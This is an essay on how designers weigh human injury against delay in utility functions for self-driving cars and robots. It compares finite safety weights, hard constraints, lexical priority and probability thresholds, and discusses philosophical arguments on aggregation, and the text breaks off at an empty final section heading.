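# Weighing human injury against speed and efficiency: very large safety weights in utility functions

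## What it means to weigh an injury against lost time

A machine that moves among people, such as a self-driving car or a warehouse robot, can usually lower the chance of hurting someone by going more slowly, but then its task takes longer. Its designers therefore have to decide how much delay to accept for a given reduction in risk. They often express this decision in numbers, giving an injury a very large negative score and each second of delay a small negative score, and have the machine take whichever action scores best on average.

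In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) asked how an autonomous vehicle should trade a small probability of injuring a person against the near-certainty of a large material cost, and whether national standards should cover such trade-offs. They listed this among the open problems of machine ethics. Most of these trade-offs arise in ordinary driving. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, points to how a car positions itself in its lane, how much room it leaves a pedestrian and how closely it follows the vehicle ahead. Each of these choices carries some risk of a crash. Because every car running the same software repeats them, a slightly riskier setting leads to more crashes.

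### Utility and expected utility

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Suppose a car nearing a pedestrian crossing will either get through on time, get through ten seconds late, or injure someone. A designer might give the first outcome 0 and the second −10, subtracting one point for each second of delay. The injury gets −H, where H, the safety weight, is the number of seconds of delay that would count as equally bad as one injury.

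The car can choose only its action, not the outcome, and each action makes some outcomes more likely and others less. Decision theorists call a set of outcomes with their probabilities a lottery, and they score it by its expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by probability. Risk analysts calculate expected deaths the same way. In Goodall's illustration, a nuclear reactor with a 0.01% chance of a meltdown that would kill 10,000 people has an expected toll of one life.

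Averaging is not obviously the right way to treat risk, since one could instead look only at the worst case or ignore sufficiently unlikely outcomes. The standard defence of averaging is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947. They started with a person's preferences between lotteries, without assigning numerical values to the outcomes, and proved that if those preferences satisfy four axioms, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks every lottery as the person does. Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies all four axioms.

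The completeness axiom requires a designer to prefer one of any two lotteries or be indifferent between them. A designer who refuses to compare injuries with delays rejects this axiom, which is different from ranking an injury as infinitely worse than a delay. Transitivity rules out circular preferences by requiring that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Independence requires that a preference between two options stay the same when each is mixed with the same third option in the same proportion. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who prefers an apple to a banana. That person should also prefer a coin that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to an identically weighted coin that gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails, because the chocolate is common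 to both.

The continuity axiom matters most for safety weights. It requires that, for any three outcomes, one good, one bad and one in between, some gamble between the good and the bad is exactly as desirable as getting the middle one for certain. At the crossing, the middle outcome is the ten-second delay, and the gamble is between getting through on time and injuring someone. If a designer is indifferent between the delay and the gamble when the probability of injury is p, then −10 = −pH, and so H = 10/p. Choosing either p or H therefore determines the other. A designer who would accept the gamble at any probability below one in a million, and refuse it at any probability above, has implicitly set H to ten million seconds.

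### Why continuity rules out an infinite weight

If the designer insists that saving ten seconds never justifies any chance of injury, however small, then carrying on is better than slowing down when the probability of injury is exactly zero, because the car arrives on time and nobody is at risk, but worse at any probability above zero. The preference reverses with no point of indifference in between, which violates continuity.

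In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) state the designer's position as an axiom called Safety First, which ranks any lottery with a positive chance of the unsafe outcome below every lottery with no such chance. They show by the same reasoning that the axiom contradicts continuity. No finite H can reproduce it, because pH falls below 10 when the positive probability p is small enough.

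Giving injury an infinite weight does not help much. If every available action carries some chance of injury, every action has an expected utility of minus infinity, and a one-in-ten chance of hitting someone scores the same as a one-in-a-billion chance. Representing a preference that always puts avoiding injury ahead of saving time takes more than one number. The mathematician Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that people whose preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, but not continuity, still rank lotteries by a sort of expected utility. Each utility is a list of numbers, and the first entry on which two lists differ decides between them.

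Whether a reasonable person must accept continuity is disputed. The philosopher Stefánsson, in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, discusses an old example in which the middle outcome is a long and very good life, the best is a life only marginally better, and the worst is death. Many people feel that no odds would justify risking death for the marginally better life. The usual reply is that people take such gambles all the time. Someone who drops a £5 note while crossing the street may go back for it, accepting a tiny chance of being killed by a car for a very small gain. Stefánsson finds this reply inconclusive, because taking such risks does not show that refusing them would be irrational, and people who take them may not have thought about dying. The street example is also a weak guide to machines that endanger other people, because the walker is risking their own life for their own £5.

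### What "minus one million" means

The theorem determines a utility function except for its scale and zero point. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, doesn't change the ranking of lotteries, so only ratios of differences between utilities are meaningful. With H at ten million, the three outcomes at the crossing, "on time", "ten seconds late" and "injury", score 0, −10 and −10,000,000. Multiplying by three and adding seven changes the scores to 7, −23 and −29,999,993. In both versions, the gap between "on time" and "injury" is a million times the gap between "on time" and "ten seconds late", and every choice comes out the same.

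An injury penalty of 1,000,000 points is uninformative unless we also know the penalty for delay. If the car loses one point per second, then H, the delay that counts as much as one injury, is a million seconds, or about twelve days. The car will then accept an injury risk of up to 1 in 100,000 to avoid a ten-second delay. If it loses one point per millisecond, H is a thousand seconds, or about 17 minutes, and the car will accept a risk of up to 1 in 100 to avoid the same delay, even though the injury penalty hasn't changed.

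This can go wrong even if nobody changes the penalty. Many control programs subtract points for delay per time step rather than per second. If an engineer shortens the step from one second to a tenth of a second but still subtracts one point per step, each second of delay loses ten points instead of one, and H falls by a factor of ten.

### Reward functions and policies

A moving machine makes a long series of choices, so engineers usually score its behaviour step by step. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training machines to make such series of choices, and its scoring rule is called the reward function. The machine's policy is its rule for what to do in each situation it can meet. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) states the goal as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. For the car, a simple reward function would give −1 for every second on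 the road and −H for each injury. The utility of a trip is then the sum of these rewards, which is minus the seconds taken, minus H times the number of injuries.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, has conjectured that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be described as maximising an expected sum of single-number rewards. Bowling and colleagues found that, for this to hold, a person's preferences must satisfy the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, plus a fifth about how the timing of events affects their value. One of the four is continuity, so a designer who writes a reward function with one finite number per step has already accepted that some probability of injury is low enough to risk for the sake of speed, and can only choose how low.

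The fifth axiom also brings in discounting. Many systems use a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, an injury 100 steps from now counts for only about 37% of its nominal penalty. If the time saved comes at once and the harm comes late, the machine effectively gives the injury less weight than the code specifies.

### A car nears a crossing

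The car can either slow down, which takes 10 extra seconds and removes a probability p of injuring someone, or carry on. Slowing has an expected loss of 10, and carrying on has an expected loss of pH. These are equal at the break-even probability, 10/H, and the car should slow when p is higher than that.

If H is ten thousand seconds, a little under three hours, the break-even probability is 1 in 1,000. Such a car would be reckless, because it would repeatedly drive through crossings without slowing when the risk of injury was 1 in 2,000. If H is ten million seconds, or about 116 days, the break-even probability is 1 in a million. If H is infinite, the break-even probability is zero, and the car slows whenever it cannot rule out an injury.

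Even an H of ten million can allow many injuries across a large fleet. Suppose that p at a typical crossing is 5 in ten million, and that the fleet makes a million crossings a day. At each one, pH is 5, which is less than the 10 seconds lost by slowing, so the car never slows. The fleet saves ten million seconds a day, or about 2,778 hours. The expected number of injuries is one every two days, or roughly 180 a year.

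The cars are working as designed. The utility function counts the day's injuries as equivalent to five million lost seconds, and the fleet saves ten million seconds by not slowing down. The number of crossings doesn't affect the choice, because it multiplies both sides equally, but it does affect how visible the result is. A risk of 5 in ten million looks negligible to anyone thinking about one car at one crossing, whereas people in a city would certainly notice 180 injuries a year. Raising H above twenty million would make the cars slow down at this crossing, but they would still drive straight through any crossing with a sufficiently lower p.

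The calculation also assumes that the car has an accurate estimate of p. Goodall describes a vehicle that estimates a 90% chance that a pedestrian is on the sidewalk ahead, a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and a 98% chance that its blind spot is clear. A car with an H of ten million has to distinguish between much smaller probabilities. It should carry on at 5 in ten million and slow at 2 in a million, so mistaking one for the other, a fourfold error, reverses its decision.

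### Three ways to write the priority of safety

Shakerinava and colleagues compare three ways of putting safety ahead of speed, one of which is a large finite weight. They use R for the risk of a policy and C for its cost, which here is delay.

With a finite weight, the machine minimises C + λR, where λ corresponds to H. Because delay and risk are added together, enough of either can outweigh the other. With a hard constraint, the machine minimises C among policies whose risk is at most a fixed limit, δ. With lexical priority, the machine minimises R first and uses C only to break ties. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being, has lexical priority over the other two laws.

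The three can agree in one situation and disagree in another. The table shows what each would have the car do at four crossings, assuming that slowing removes the risk entirely, H is ten million seconds, and the constraint limits the risk at each crossing to 1 in a million.

| Chance of injury if the car carries on | Delay from slowing | Finite weight | Hard constraint | Lexical priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
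| 5 in ten million | 10 seconds | Carry on | Carry on | Slow |
| 5 in ten million | 1 second | Slow | Carry on | Slow |
| 2 in a million | 10 seconds | Slow | Slow | Slow |
| 2 in a million | 60 seconds | Carry on | Slow | Slow |

Under the finite weight, the car slows for a small risk when slowing adds little delay, and accepts a larger risk when slowing adds a lot. Under the constraint, it accepts any delay to get the risk below 1 in a million, but will not give up even one second to lower it further. Under lexical priority, it would wait an hour to remove the smallest risk it could detect.

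Constraints can also require random choices when the limit applies to average risk rather than to each crossing. Suppose p is 5 in ten million at every crossing and the average must not exceed half of that. The fastest policy that complies is to slow at half the crossings, chosen at random. Shakerinava and colleagues note that an optimal policy under constraints may need to randomise in this way, whereas finite weights and lexical priority always allow an optimal policy that does not. They attribute this difference to the axioms, since constraints violate both independence and continuity, while lexical priority violates only continuity.

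When a perfectly safe action exists, lexical priority and a constraint with a limit of zero pick the same action. When none exists, nothing satisfies the constraint, so the machine has no instruction, while lexical priority still selects the least dangerous action. Lexical priority has its own problem, because very many acts carry some chance, however small, of killing an innocent person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry raises this problem about absolute prohibitions in general.

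A designer choosing among these forms faces three questions that can't be settled by arithmetic. The first is whether a machine should trade injury against time at all, or always put safety first. If some trade is acceptable, the second is how large H has to be, given that an H of ten million seconds still allowed an injury every two days. The third is whether anyone can set H consistently. Agencies that put a money value on preventing a death, engineers who tune a penalty until the car drives sensibly, and pedestrians who answer a survey are all in effect choosing a break-even probability, and their choices may differ.

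## Whether avoiding injury can have absolute priority when every action carries some risk

If avoiding injury has lexical priority, no amount of saved time can make up for an injury. Many people rank other harms in the same way. They would rather give everyone in a crowd a mild, brief headache than kill an innocent person, however large the crowd. Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, reports that the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson thought this view obviously true, although Alastair Norcross has argued against it.

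Some moral theories make similar claims about whole classes of action. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, cites Immanuel Kant, who thought people must keep their promises whatever the consequences, and Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought nobody may ever knowingly punish an innocent person.

Defenders of such views can make their case without claiming that a life has infinite value. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, appeals to the idea that a good result sometimes counts in favour of an act only if the act wrongs nobody. If a society became happy by torturing a child, its happiness would do little or nothing to justify the torture. Similarly, the minutes a delivery robot saves might count in favour of its action only if it doesn't run anyone over to save them, however many it saves.

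In all these examples, people know what their choice will lead to, but a car nearing a crossing can only estimate the probability of each outcome. It isn't obvious how a rule about injuries that are certain to happen should extend to injuries that are only possible.

### How likely must the injury be?

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this question as an objection to absolute prohibitions in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). In their example, a skier is about to cause several deaths, and nobody can tell whether he is doing it on purpose. They assumed that an absolutist would forbid killing him if he was acting unintentionally, so the absolutist has to explain how sure a rescuer must be that he is acting on purpose. Huemer preferred the example of criminal trials, because many absolutists would allow killing the skier in either case. He also extended the argument to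 every theory that includes lexical priority.

A court can never be certain that a defendant is guilty, so a ban on punishing the innocent needs a rule for how likely innocence must be before the ban applies. Huemer considers three options, in which the ban applies at any probability of innocence above zero, only at certainty, or above some threshold in between.

If any chance of injuring someone is enough to make an action wrong, almost every action is wrong. On his blog, Fake Nous, Huemer gives the example of someone who might be carrying a deadly disease. Knowingly infecting and killing a neighbour is wrong, and nobody can be completely certain of being healthy, so under this rule nobody may go near anyone. A car that followed the rule could never leave its depot, and even staying parked might break it, since a parked car can block an ambulance.

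If avoiding injury has absolute priority only when an action is certain to injure someone, the priority never applies. Even driving a car into a crowd at full speed is only very likely to hurt someone.

A threshold seems more sensible, and it resembles the hard constraint that an engineer might write, but it can allow every action in a series while forbidding the series as a whole. Suppose the limit is a 1 in a million chance of injury, and a car carries on through a crossing where the chance is 9 in ten million. The rule allows this if the time saved is worth enough. It also allows the same choice at the next crossing, but the chance of an injury at one or other of the two is about 1.8 in a million, which is over the limit. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one injury in a thousand such crossings is 1 − (1 − 0.0000009)^1000, or about 9 in ten thousand, which is 900 times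 the limit. For a fleet that makes a million such crossings in a day, the chance of injuring at least one person is about 59%.

Huemer thinks this breaks a principle that is hard to give up. If it is right to do A whether or not you do B, and right to do B whether or not you do A, then it is right to do both. The words "whether or not" exclude cases in which one act changes the effect of the other. For example, cutting either of two wires might make a bomb safe, while cutting both sets it off. Crossings do not interact in this way, because carrying on at one doesn't make the next more dangerous.

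### Attempts to save the threshold

One repair is to apply the risk limit to a whole series of acts. A fleet making a million crossings a day would then have to keep the risk of each crossing to about 1 in a trillion to hold the day's total at 1 in a million. To hold a year's total at that level, it would have to keep each crossing to about 3 in a quadrillion. Huemer makes the same point about courts. Even if courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the limit, the total risk of convicting an innocent person over millions of trials would be far above the limit.

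Counting each agent's risks separately doesn't help. Huemer notes that a jury that had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence would then need stronger evidence than a new jury hearing the same case. Similarly, a new car could drive faster than an identical car that had used up its allowance of risk, and a company could get a new allowance by splitting its fleet between two subsidiaries.

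Another repair limits the risk to each individual. This suits a fleet better, because a fleet spreads its risk over a whole city and may expose each resident to very little. Huemer objects with the example of a soldier fighting a just war, with the limit set at 10%. The soldier can end the war by shooting one man, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. He can instead have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. Each resident of the ten cities faces a risk of exactly 10%, so the rule forbids the shooting but permits destroying a city.

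Some absolutists would restrict the prohibition to intentional harm, following the doctrine of double effect, which treats intended harm as worse than harm foreseen as a side effect. Huemer doubts that this escapes the problem, because a person can intend to harm someone who is only probably innocent. The restriction is also of little use for road safety. If a car hits a pedestrian while going through a crossing quickly to save time, the harm is unintended, so the prohibition would not cover the injuries that a safety weight is supposed to prevent.

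Huemer proposes giving the prohibited result a large finite weight W, and a probability p of that result a weight of p × W. This is the same calculation as pH for the car. He adds that a finite weight still allows rights and justice to prevail in all but extreme circumstances.

### Taking the least dangerous option

Lee-Stronach argues that the trouble comes from judging each act by itself. He says an acceptable rule should give a verdict on every act, allow some risky acts, and forbid some acts that are not certain to wrong anyone. It should also give the same verdict on the same conduct however we describe it, and when two acts would do equal good, it should allow only the less wrongful one. He proves that no rule meets all these conditions if it decides whether an act is absolutely forbidden without comparing it to the alternatives.

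Lexical priority does compare risky actions, and Lee-Stronach shows that it can meet the conditions. It still picks the least dangerous action when none is perfectly safe, which answers the objection that the car would have no permissible action.

The drawback of lexical priority is clearest when two options are almost equally safe. Suppose a car can take a quick route with an injury risk of 0.0000010001 or a slow route with an injury risk of 0.0000010000, and the quick route saves an hour. The risks differ by 1 in ten billion. Under lexical priority, the car takes the slow route, and would do so even if the quick one saved a week. Over ten billion trips, the slow route prevents one injury on average and adds ten billion hours of travel, which is more than a million years. Speed affects the choice only if the two risks are exactly equal, which is rarely true of estimates with ten decimal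 places.

Lee-Stronach accepts that this rule ranks even the slightest chance of doing right above even a certainty of doing good. He thinks his idea about conditional value can justify this. The idea explains why saving an hour cannot excuse running someone over, but it is a less convincing reason to ignore the hour when the faster route is practically as safe.

He also describes a less strict rule, under which each further benefit counts for less than the one before, so their total never reaches the value of the duty. In Smith's illustration, the first headache counts as a harm of 1, the second ½, the third ¼ and so on, while a death counts as a harm of 2. No number of headaches is as bad as a death, but an even chance of a death counts as a harm of 1, so it is no worse than a single headache. A designer could avoid that result by making the values shrink more slowly, but Smith notes that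 the rule would still give different people's headaches different weights.

### Ignoring the smallest risks

Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, argued that lexical priority can guide risky choices if it borrows more from decision theory. According to Smith, who builds on this work, it borrows multidimensional utility (which uses lists of numbers like Hausner's) and a de minimis threshold (a probability below which the decision-maker may ignore an outcome).

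In Smith's example, a friend has a headache, and driving to the pharmacy for painkillers carries a 1 in ten million chance of killing someone. He scores a death as (−1, 0) and a headache as (0, −1), and compares the second numbers only if the first are equal. Without a threshold for ignoring small probabilities, staying at home is always better, because the risk of a death makes the drive's first number slightly negative. Smith then sets a threshold of 1 in five million. The fatal accident is less likely than that, so he drops it and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. The drive now scores (0, 0), which is better than the (0, −1) for staying at home.

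This threshold doesn't solve the problem of the two routes. Both carry a risk of about 1 in a million, which is above 1 in five million, so the rule ignores neither risk, and the car still gives up the hour for a small difference between them.

A more serious problem, which Smith himself explains, is that the result depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. Suppose the friend takes a pill at random from a pile of ten million, of which ten are poisoned and the rest are painkillers. The threshold is again one in five million.

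| How the outcomes are divided | Chance of each poisoning outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome for all ten poisoned pills | 1 in a million | Handing over a pill is wrong |
| A separate outcome for each poisoned pill | 1 in ten million | Handing over a pill is permissible |
| A separate outcome for every pill in the pile | 1 in ten million | No result, because every outcome drops out |

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, raises this objection to all theories that ignore improbable possibilities. He imagines two military commanders, Boris and Doris, who want to test identical missiles. Each missile has a 0.004 chance of going astray and killing civilians, and each commander may ignore any outcome with a probability below 0.003. If Boris's missile goes astray, it will hit a building with 100 people in it, so he has to count that outcome and may not fire. If Doris's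 goes astray, it will hit one of two buildings, with 99 people in one and 101 in the other. Each outcome has a probability of 0.002, so she may ignore both and fire. Similarly, a car's software might ignore the risk of hitting a pedestrian because it lists "hits her left side" and "hits her right side" as separate outcomes.

Lee-Stronach tried to avoid the problem by ignoring an outcome only if it is improbable relative to the most likely one. The most likely outcome is then never ignored, so the calculation always gives a result. Barrington replies that the result still depends on how the outcomes are described. With a relative threshold of 0.003, an agent can ignore a 0.002 chance of disaster beside a 0.998 chance of safety. But if we split the safe outcome into two equally likely versions, each has a probability of 0.499. The disaster is then about 0.004 times as likely as either version,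 so the agent has to count it.

Barrington also has objections that do not depend on how risks are described. A doctor who may ignore risks below 1 in 500,000 would be indifferent between a clear dose of vaccine with a 1 in 100 million chance of killing the patient and a pink dose with a 1 in a million chance, although the pink dose is a hundred times deadlier. The threshold could move to between those two risks, but it would have to move again if a third, even safer dose became available. The doctor would then have to count the clear dose's risk, and would rank that dose below giving no vaccine, having previously ranked it above. Ignoring a small risk also means ignoring how severe the harm would be. If the chance of hitting someone on the way to work is small enough to ignore, a driver would be just as willing to take a car that would set off the world's nuclear weapons if it hit anyone.

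### Two other ways to decide what to ignore

Smith proposes ignoring outcomes that are abnormal rather than improbable. He calls an outcome abnormal to the extent that it would need a special explanation. A fatal crash on a short drive by a sober driver would need one, such as failed brakes. Drawing a particular pill at random from a pile would not, and this holds however finely we divide the outcomes. Handing over a pill is therefore wrong under any of the descriptions.

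This avoids the collapse, but whether a machine ignores an outcome no longer depends on how likely that outcome is. Smith notes that his rule forbids handing over a pill even if only one in a billion is poisoned. The rule would presumably also forbid a robot to act on a sensor that failed at random once in a billion readings, since no single failure would need a special explanation. Smith also admits that a probable outcome can count as abnormal, so that an agent may ignore it, and he finds this troubling. His examples of special explanations for a crash include a person running out in front of the car. A visible child at the kerb would make that outcome more normal, but without such a warning the car might ignore one of the main reasons for driving slowly near people.

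Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, construct a different version, which they call tail discounting. The agent sorts outcomes from worst to best. An outcome belongs to the bad tail if the chance of getting it or anything worse is no greater than the threshold, and a matching tail contains the very good outcomes. The agent compares options by their expected value outside the tails and uses the tails only to break ties.

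Tail discounting handles the case of Barrington's commanders, because the chance of at least 99 deaths is 0.004 for both, which is above the threshold. It also gives the right answer about the vaccine, because the doses tie outside the tails and the clear dose's lower risk breaks the tie. It does not answer Huemer's objection. If two crossings each carry a risk of 9 in ten million, each still falls below a limit of 1 in a million when the car considers them separately, but their combined risk exceeds it.

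The weight given to a risk also jumps steeply at the probability threshold. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a year of suffering for 10^80 people, at a probability just below the threshold, would count as no worse than an hour of suffering for one person at a probability one trillionth greater. They do not think this view is tenable.

### Absolute priority for catastrophes only

A designer could reserve lexical priority for the very worst outcomes. Philosophers have developed this idea for the precautionary principle, which in environmental and chemical regulation calls for action against serious threats before the science is certain. Stefánsson's *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* describes the version that Bartha and DesRoches proposed in 2021 and Steel and Bartha developed in 2023. It scores a catastrophe as −1 and everything else as 0, and ranks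 the option with the lower probability of catastrophe higher. Ordinary costs and benefits matter only if those probabilities are equal.

Supporters of absolute priority defend it partly on practical grounds. They argue that when nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably, a rule that only requires knowing which option is less likely to end in catastrophe may work better than one that requires exact figures. This defence is reasonable when one option is plainly more dangerous than the other, but it doesn't help with the two routes, because ranking their risks requires accuracy to ten decimal places.

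Stefánsson's objection concerns the line between catastrophes and lesser harms. Suppose a government deciding on a lockdown gives absolute priority to avoiding catastrophe, and counts it as a catastrophe if x patients need intensive care. Its advisers agree that without a lockdown there will be at most x − 1, and that the economic gain from staying open would justify that harm. Then an adviser whom nobody trusts predicts x. Because there is some chance that he is right, no economic gain, however large, can now justify staying open, even though his prediction is only one patient above the others' maximum.

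Making the line vague does not remove the problem. If one more patient never turns an acceptable outcome into a catastrophe, the government can move through a series of policies, each with one more patient and a little more economic gain, and prefer each policy to the one before. The series ends in a clearly catastrophic outcome, which the government must rank below its starting point, so its preferences form a cycle. To avoid this, it would have to hold that somewhere in the series neither of two neighbouring policies is permissible. If those were the only two available, it would have no permissible option. Stefánsson shows that a threshold for ignoring small probabilities leads to the same three results, and extends the point to the theories of Lee-Stronach and Smith.

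Under a lexical rule that covered broken bones but not bruises, some saving of time would justify certainly bruising a pedestrian, but no saving would justify even the slightest additional chance of a hairline fracture. Laws also draw sharp lines that rarely seem incoherent, but a speed limit doesn't imply that driving one mile an hour over it is worse than any possible delay.

Stefánsson allows that the lexical model may sometimes do better in practice than trying to calculate expected utility. He is also willing to grant that some catastrophes, such as human extinction, differ in kind from anything short of them. Most injuries have no such clear boundary separating them from lesser harms.

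### What a very large finite weight leaves unsolved

With a finite weight, the car takes the slow route only if H is above 36 trillion seconds, or about 1.1 million years of delay per injury, so a car with any ordinary weight sensibly takes the quick one. The value of a harm also never jumps. For these cases, Huemer's solution is better than any of the lexical rules.

Giving each injury a fixed weight has its own difficulty when harms can grow without limit. Barrington describes Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger asks for a man's wallet and promises to pay him back double its value. The man doubts him, so the stranger raises the offer until its size outweighs the doubt, finally promising 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. Someone who maximises expected value hands over the wallet. A threat to injure people would work the same way on a robot that adds up injuries at a fixed weight, if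 the stranger could name as many victims as he liked and the robot's estimate of the threat's probability did not fall as fast as the number of victims rose.

Beckstead and Thomas show that this is hard to avoid without serious drawbacks. In their main example, a dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with probability 0.999. The next ticket gives a hundred years, again with a probability 0.1% lower, and so on. Each exchange looks good. After 50,000 of them, the man has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and he soon dies.

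Beckstead and Thomas call someone who accepts every exchange reckless, and someone who refuses one, however much it offers, timid. They prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. Under a non-transitive theory, each ticket can be better than the one before even though the last is not better than the first.

The same choice arises for harms. A reckless agent would accept the certainty of any finite harm, such as 1,000 years of suffering, to avoid a one in a trillion chance of a sufficiently greater harm. Beckstead and Thomas also argue that reckless agents must prefer any chance of an infinite benefit to any finite benefit, and that infinite harms raise similar problems. So if weights are finite but have no overall limit, any harm that could conceivably be infinite again gets a kind of absolute priority.

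The usual way to be timid is to set a limit on how bad things can get. Near that limit, further harm hardly counts. If ten billion people suffering for a year came very close to it, an agent might choose a coin toss that makes 10^80 people suffer on heads over one that makes ten billion suffer on heads, because the first toss gives one person a second enjoyable day on tails. The value of helping someone would also depend on how much suffering there is in distant galaxies, since that affects how near the limit is. Giving up transitivity leaves an agent open to cycles like the one in the lockdown example. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give it up, though they leave a full discussion to others.

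A warehouse robot can hurt only the people within its reach, which limits the harm it has to consider, so its designers can use a finite weight without worrying about 10^80 victims. But they do need accurate estimates of the risks that the weight multiplies. If they set the injury weight H at ten trillion seconds, to give avoiding injury almost absolute priority, a difference in risk of 3.6 in ten billion outweighs an hour of delay. An error of 1 in a hundred million in the estimated risk shifts the comparison by 100,000 seconds, or nearly 28 hours, so it can easily decide the choice. Such an error would be very hard to detect from experience, because a risk of that size produces an average of one injury in a hundred million trips.

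## Whether many small savings of time can outweigh one serious injury

With H at ten million seconds, saving one second for each of ten million people counts for as much as preventing one injury. The fleet in the crossing example makes this kind of trade, saving ten seconds on each of two million crossings for every person its cars injure. The injured person may lose a leg, while nobody gains more than ten seconds at any crossing.

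Philosophers use the term "aggregation" for adding up benefits and harms to different people. Kelleher (2014) writes in *Relevance and Non-Consequentialist Aggregation* that most consequentialists, who judge actions by the value of their results, accept aggregation without limit. They think a small benefit to each of many people can outweigh a large benefit to each of a few if the larger group is big enough, but most non-consequentialists disagree.

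### The transmitter room

Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, quotes a well-known case against unlimited aggregation from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other*. Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station. It has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. To free him, rescuers would have to switch off the transmitter for fifteen minutes while a large audience is watching a World Cup match with an hour left. Waiting would prolong his pain but not worsen the injury. Scanlon thinks they should free Jones at once, however many people are watching. Bertram, writing during the 2006 World Cup, joked that this fails as an appeal to common moral convictions.

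With a finite weight, the answer depends on the size of the audience. Suppose an hour of Jones's pain counts as much as a year of missed football. A year contains 35,040 quarter-hours, so Jones should wait if more than 35,040 people are watching. If his pain counts a thousand times as much, the threshold rises to about 35 million viewers, which a World Cup match can easily exceed.

Scanlon reaches his answer through contractualism. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) explains that, under this theory, an action is wrong if it would break any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Only the reasons of single individuals count, so people cannot pool their complaints. A person also cannot reasonably reject a principle because it burdens them if every alternative would burden someone else much more. Jones's hour of shocks is therefore weighed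 against one viewer's missed quarter of an hour, however many viewers there are.

The transmitter room differs from the crossing in two ways. Rescuers who wait leave Jones in pain that they did not cause, whereas a car that hits a pedestrian causes the injury. But Jones is certain to suffer, while the pedestrian only faces a risk of injury.

### From headaches to a death in small steps

In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) argues that some finite number of mild headaches is worse than one person's early death. He starts from the claim, which few people would deny, that one mild ankle sprain is not worse than billions of mild headaches, and infers that enough headaches are worse than a sprain. Similarly, enough sprains are worse than a broken ankle, and so on through increasingly serious injuries until enough mutilations are worse than a death. If "worse than" is transitive, enough headaches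 are worse than a death. A designer could extend the chain downwards, since enough ten-second delays are presumably worse than one headache.

Someone who rejects the conclusion must give up a premise. One option is to deny one of the steps, most naturally the last, on the grounds that death is unlike any other harm. Norcross replies that one death would then be worse than the severe mutilation of everyone in the universe. He finds denying an earlier step even less plausible.

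Larry Temkin instead questions transitivity, using Stuart Rachels's example. The example begins with a very long life containing two years of excruciating torture. In each later version of the life, the pain is slightly milder but lasts twice as long, and the life seems worse than the one before. The last version contains about 32 million years of a mildly annoying hangnail, yet it seems better than the first. Temkin suggests scoring the badness of the two years of torture at 7 and giving a hangnail a score that can approach 1 but never exceed it. Norcross points out that if every life is worse than the one before, the scores must rise at every step, so a series that begins at 7 cannot end below 1.

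Giving up transitivity can also leave someone with no acceptable choice. Norcross imagines a runaway trolley whose driver can steer it towards one death, a million broken legs or ten billion headaches. If the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than the death, then every option is worse than one of the others.

Others deny that headaches and deaths can be compared, which amounts to rejecting the completeness axiom. Norcross replies that incomparability gives no reason to let the headaches continue rather than kill someone to stop them. Non-consequentialists, who don't think the ranking of outcomes settles how to act, can agree that the headaches are worse and still think it wrong to kill someone to stop them.

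### Deaths accepted for convenience

Norcross also argues that most people already accept a similar trade. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would very probably save many lives each year, and the main drawback would be inconvenience. Yet most people don't think the country is obliged to impose one. Accident law reflects the same attitude. In *Pricelessness and Life*, Keating (2005) writes that we treat life as beyond price and also trade it against goods as ordinary as convenience, and he thinks we are right to do so.

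Norcross looks for a difference that would make the speed limit acceptable and the killing wrong. One candidate is that nobody can identify the people who die because of a higher limit. He replies by imagining a governor who wants to kill the few survivors of a disaster in New York. He argues that killing them with a hydrogen bomb, so that nobody ever learns who they were, would be no better than rounding them up and recording their names first.

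Another objection is that faster roads benefit the people who die on them. Norcross answers that some of the victims are pedestrians, and others die from vehicle pollution without ever going near a car. Many victims are also children, who did not choose the risk.

Some people would say that a government that sets a high speed limit lets people die rather than kills them. Norcross thinks this distinction helps only if killing one person is worse than letting any number die, even everyone in the universe, which he finds unacceptable. A company whose cars hit pedestrians could hardly use this defence anyway.

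The comparison shows that many people are inconsistent if they accept the speed limit but reject all such trades, though not which judgment they should change. Norcross mentions that some people respond by deciding that a 50 mph limit is obligatory after all. He answers that the same reasoning would support limits of 40 or 30 mph, and eventually a ban on private cars, which very few people would accept.

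### Counting only harms of similar seriousness

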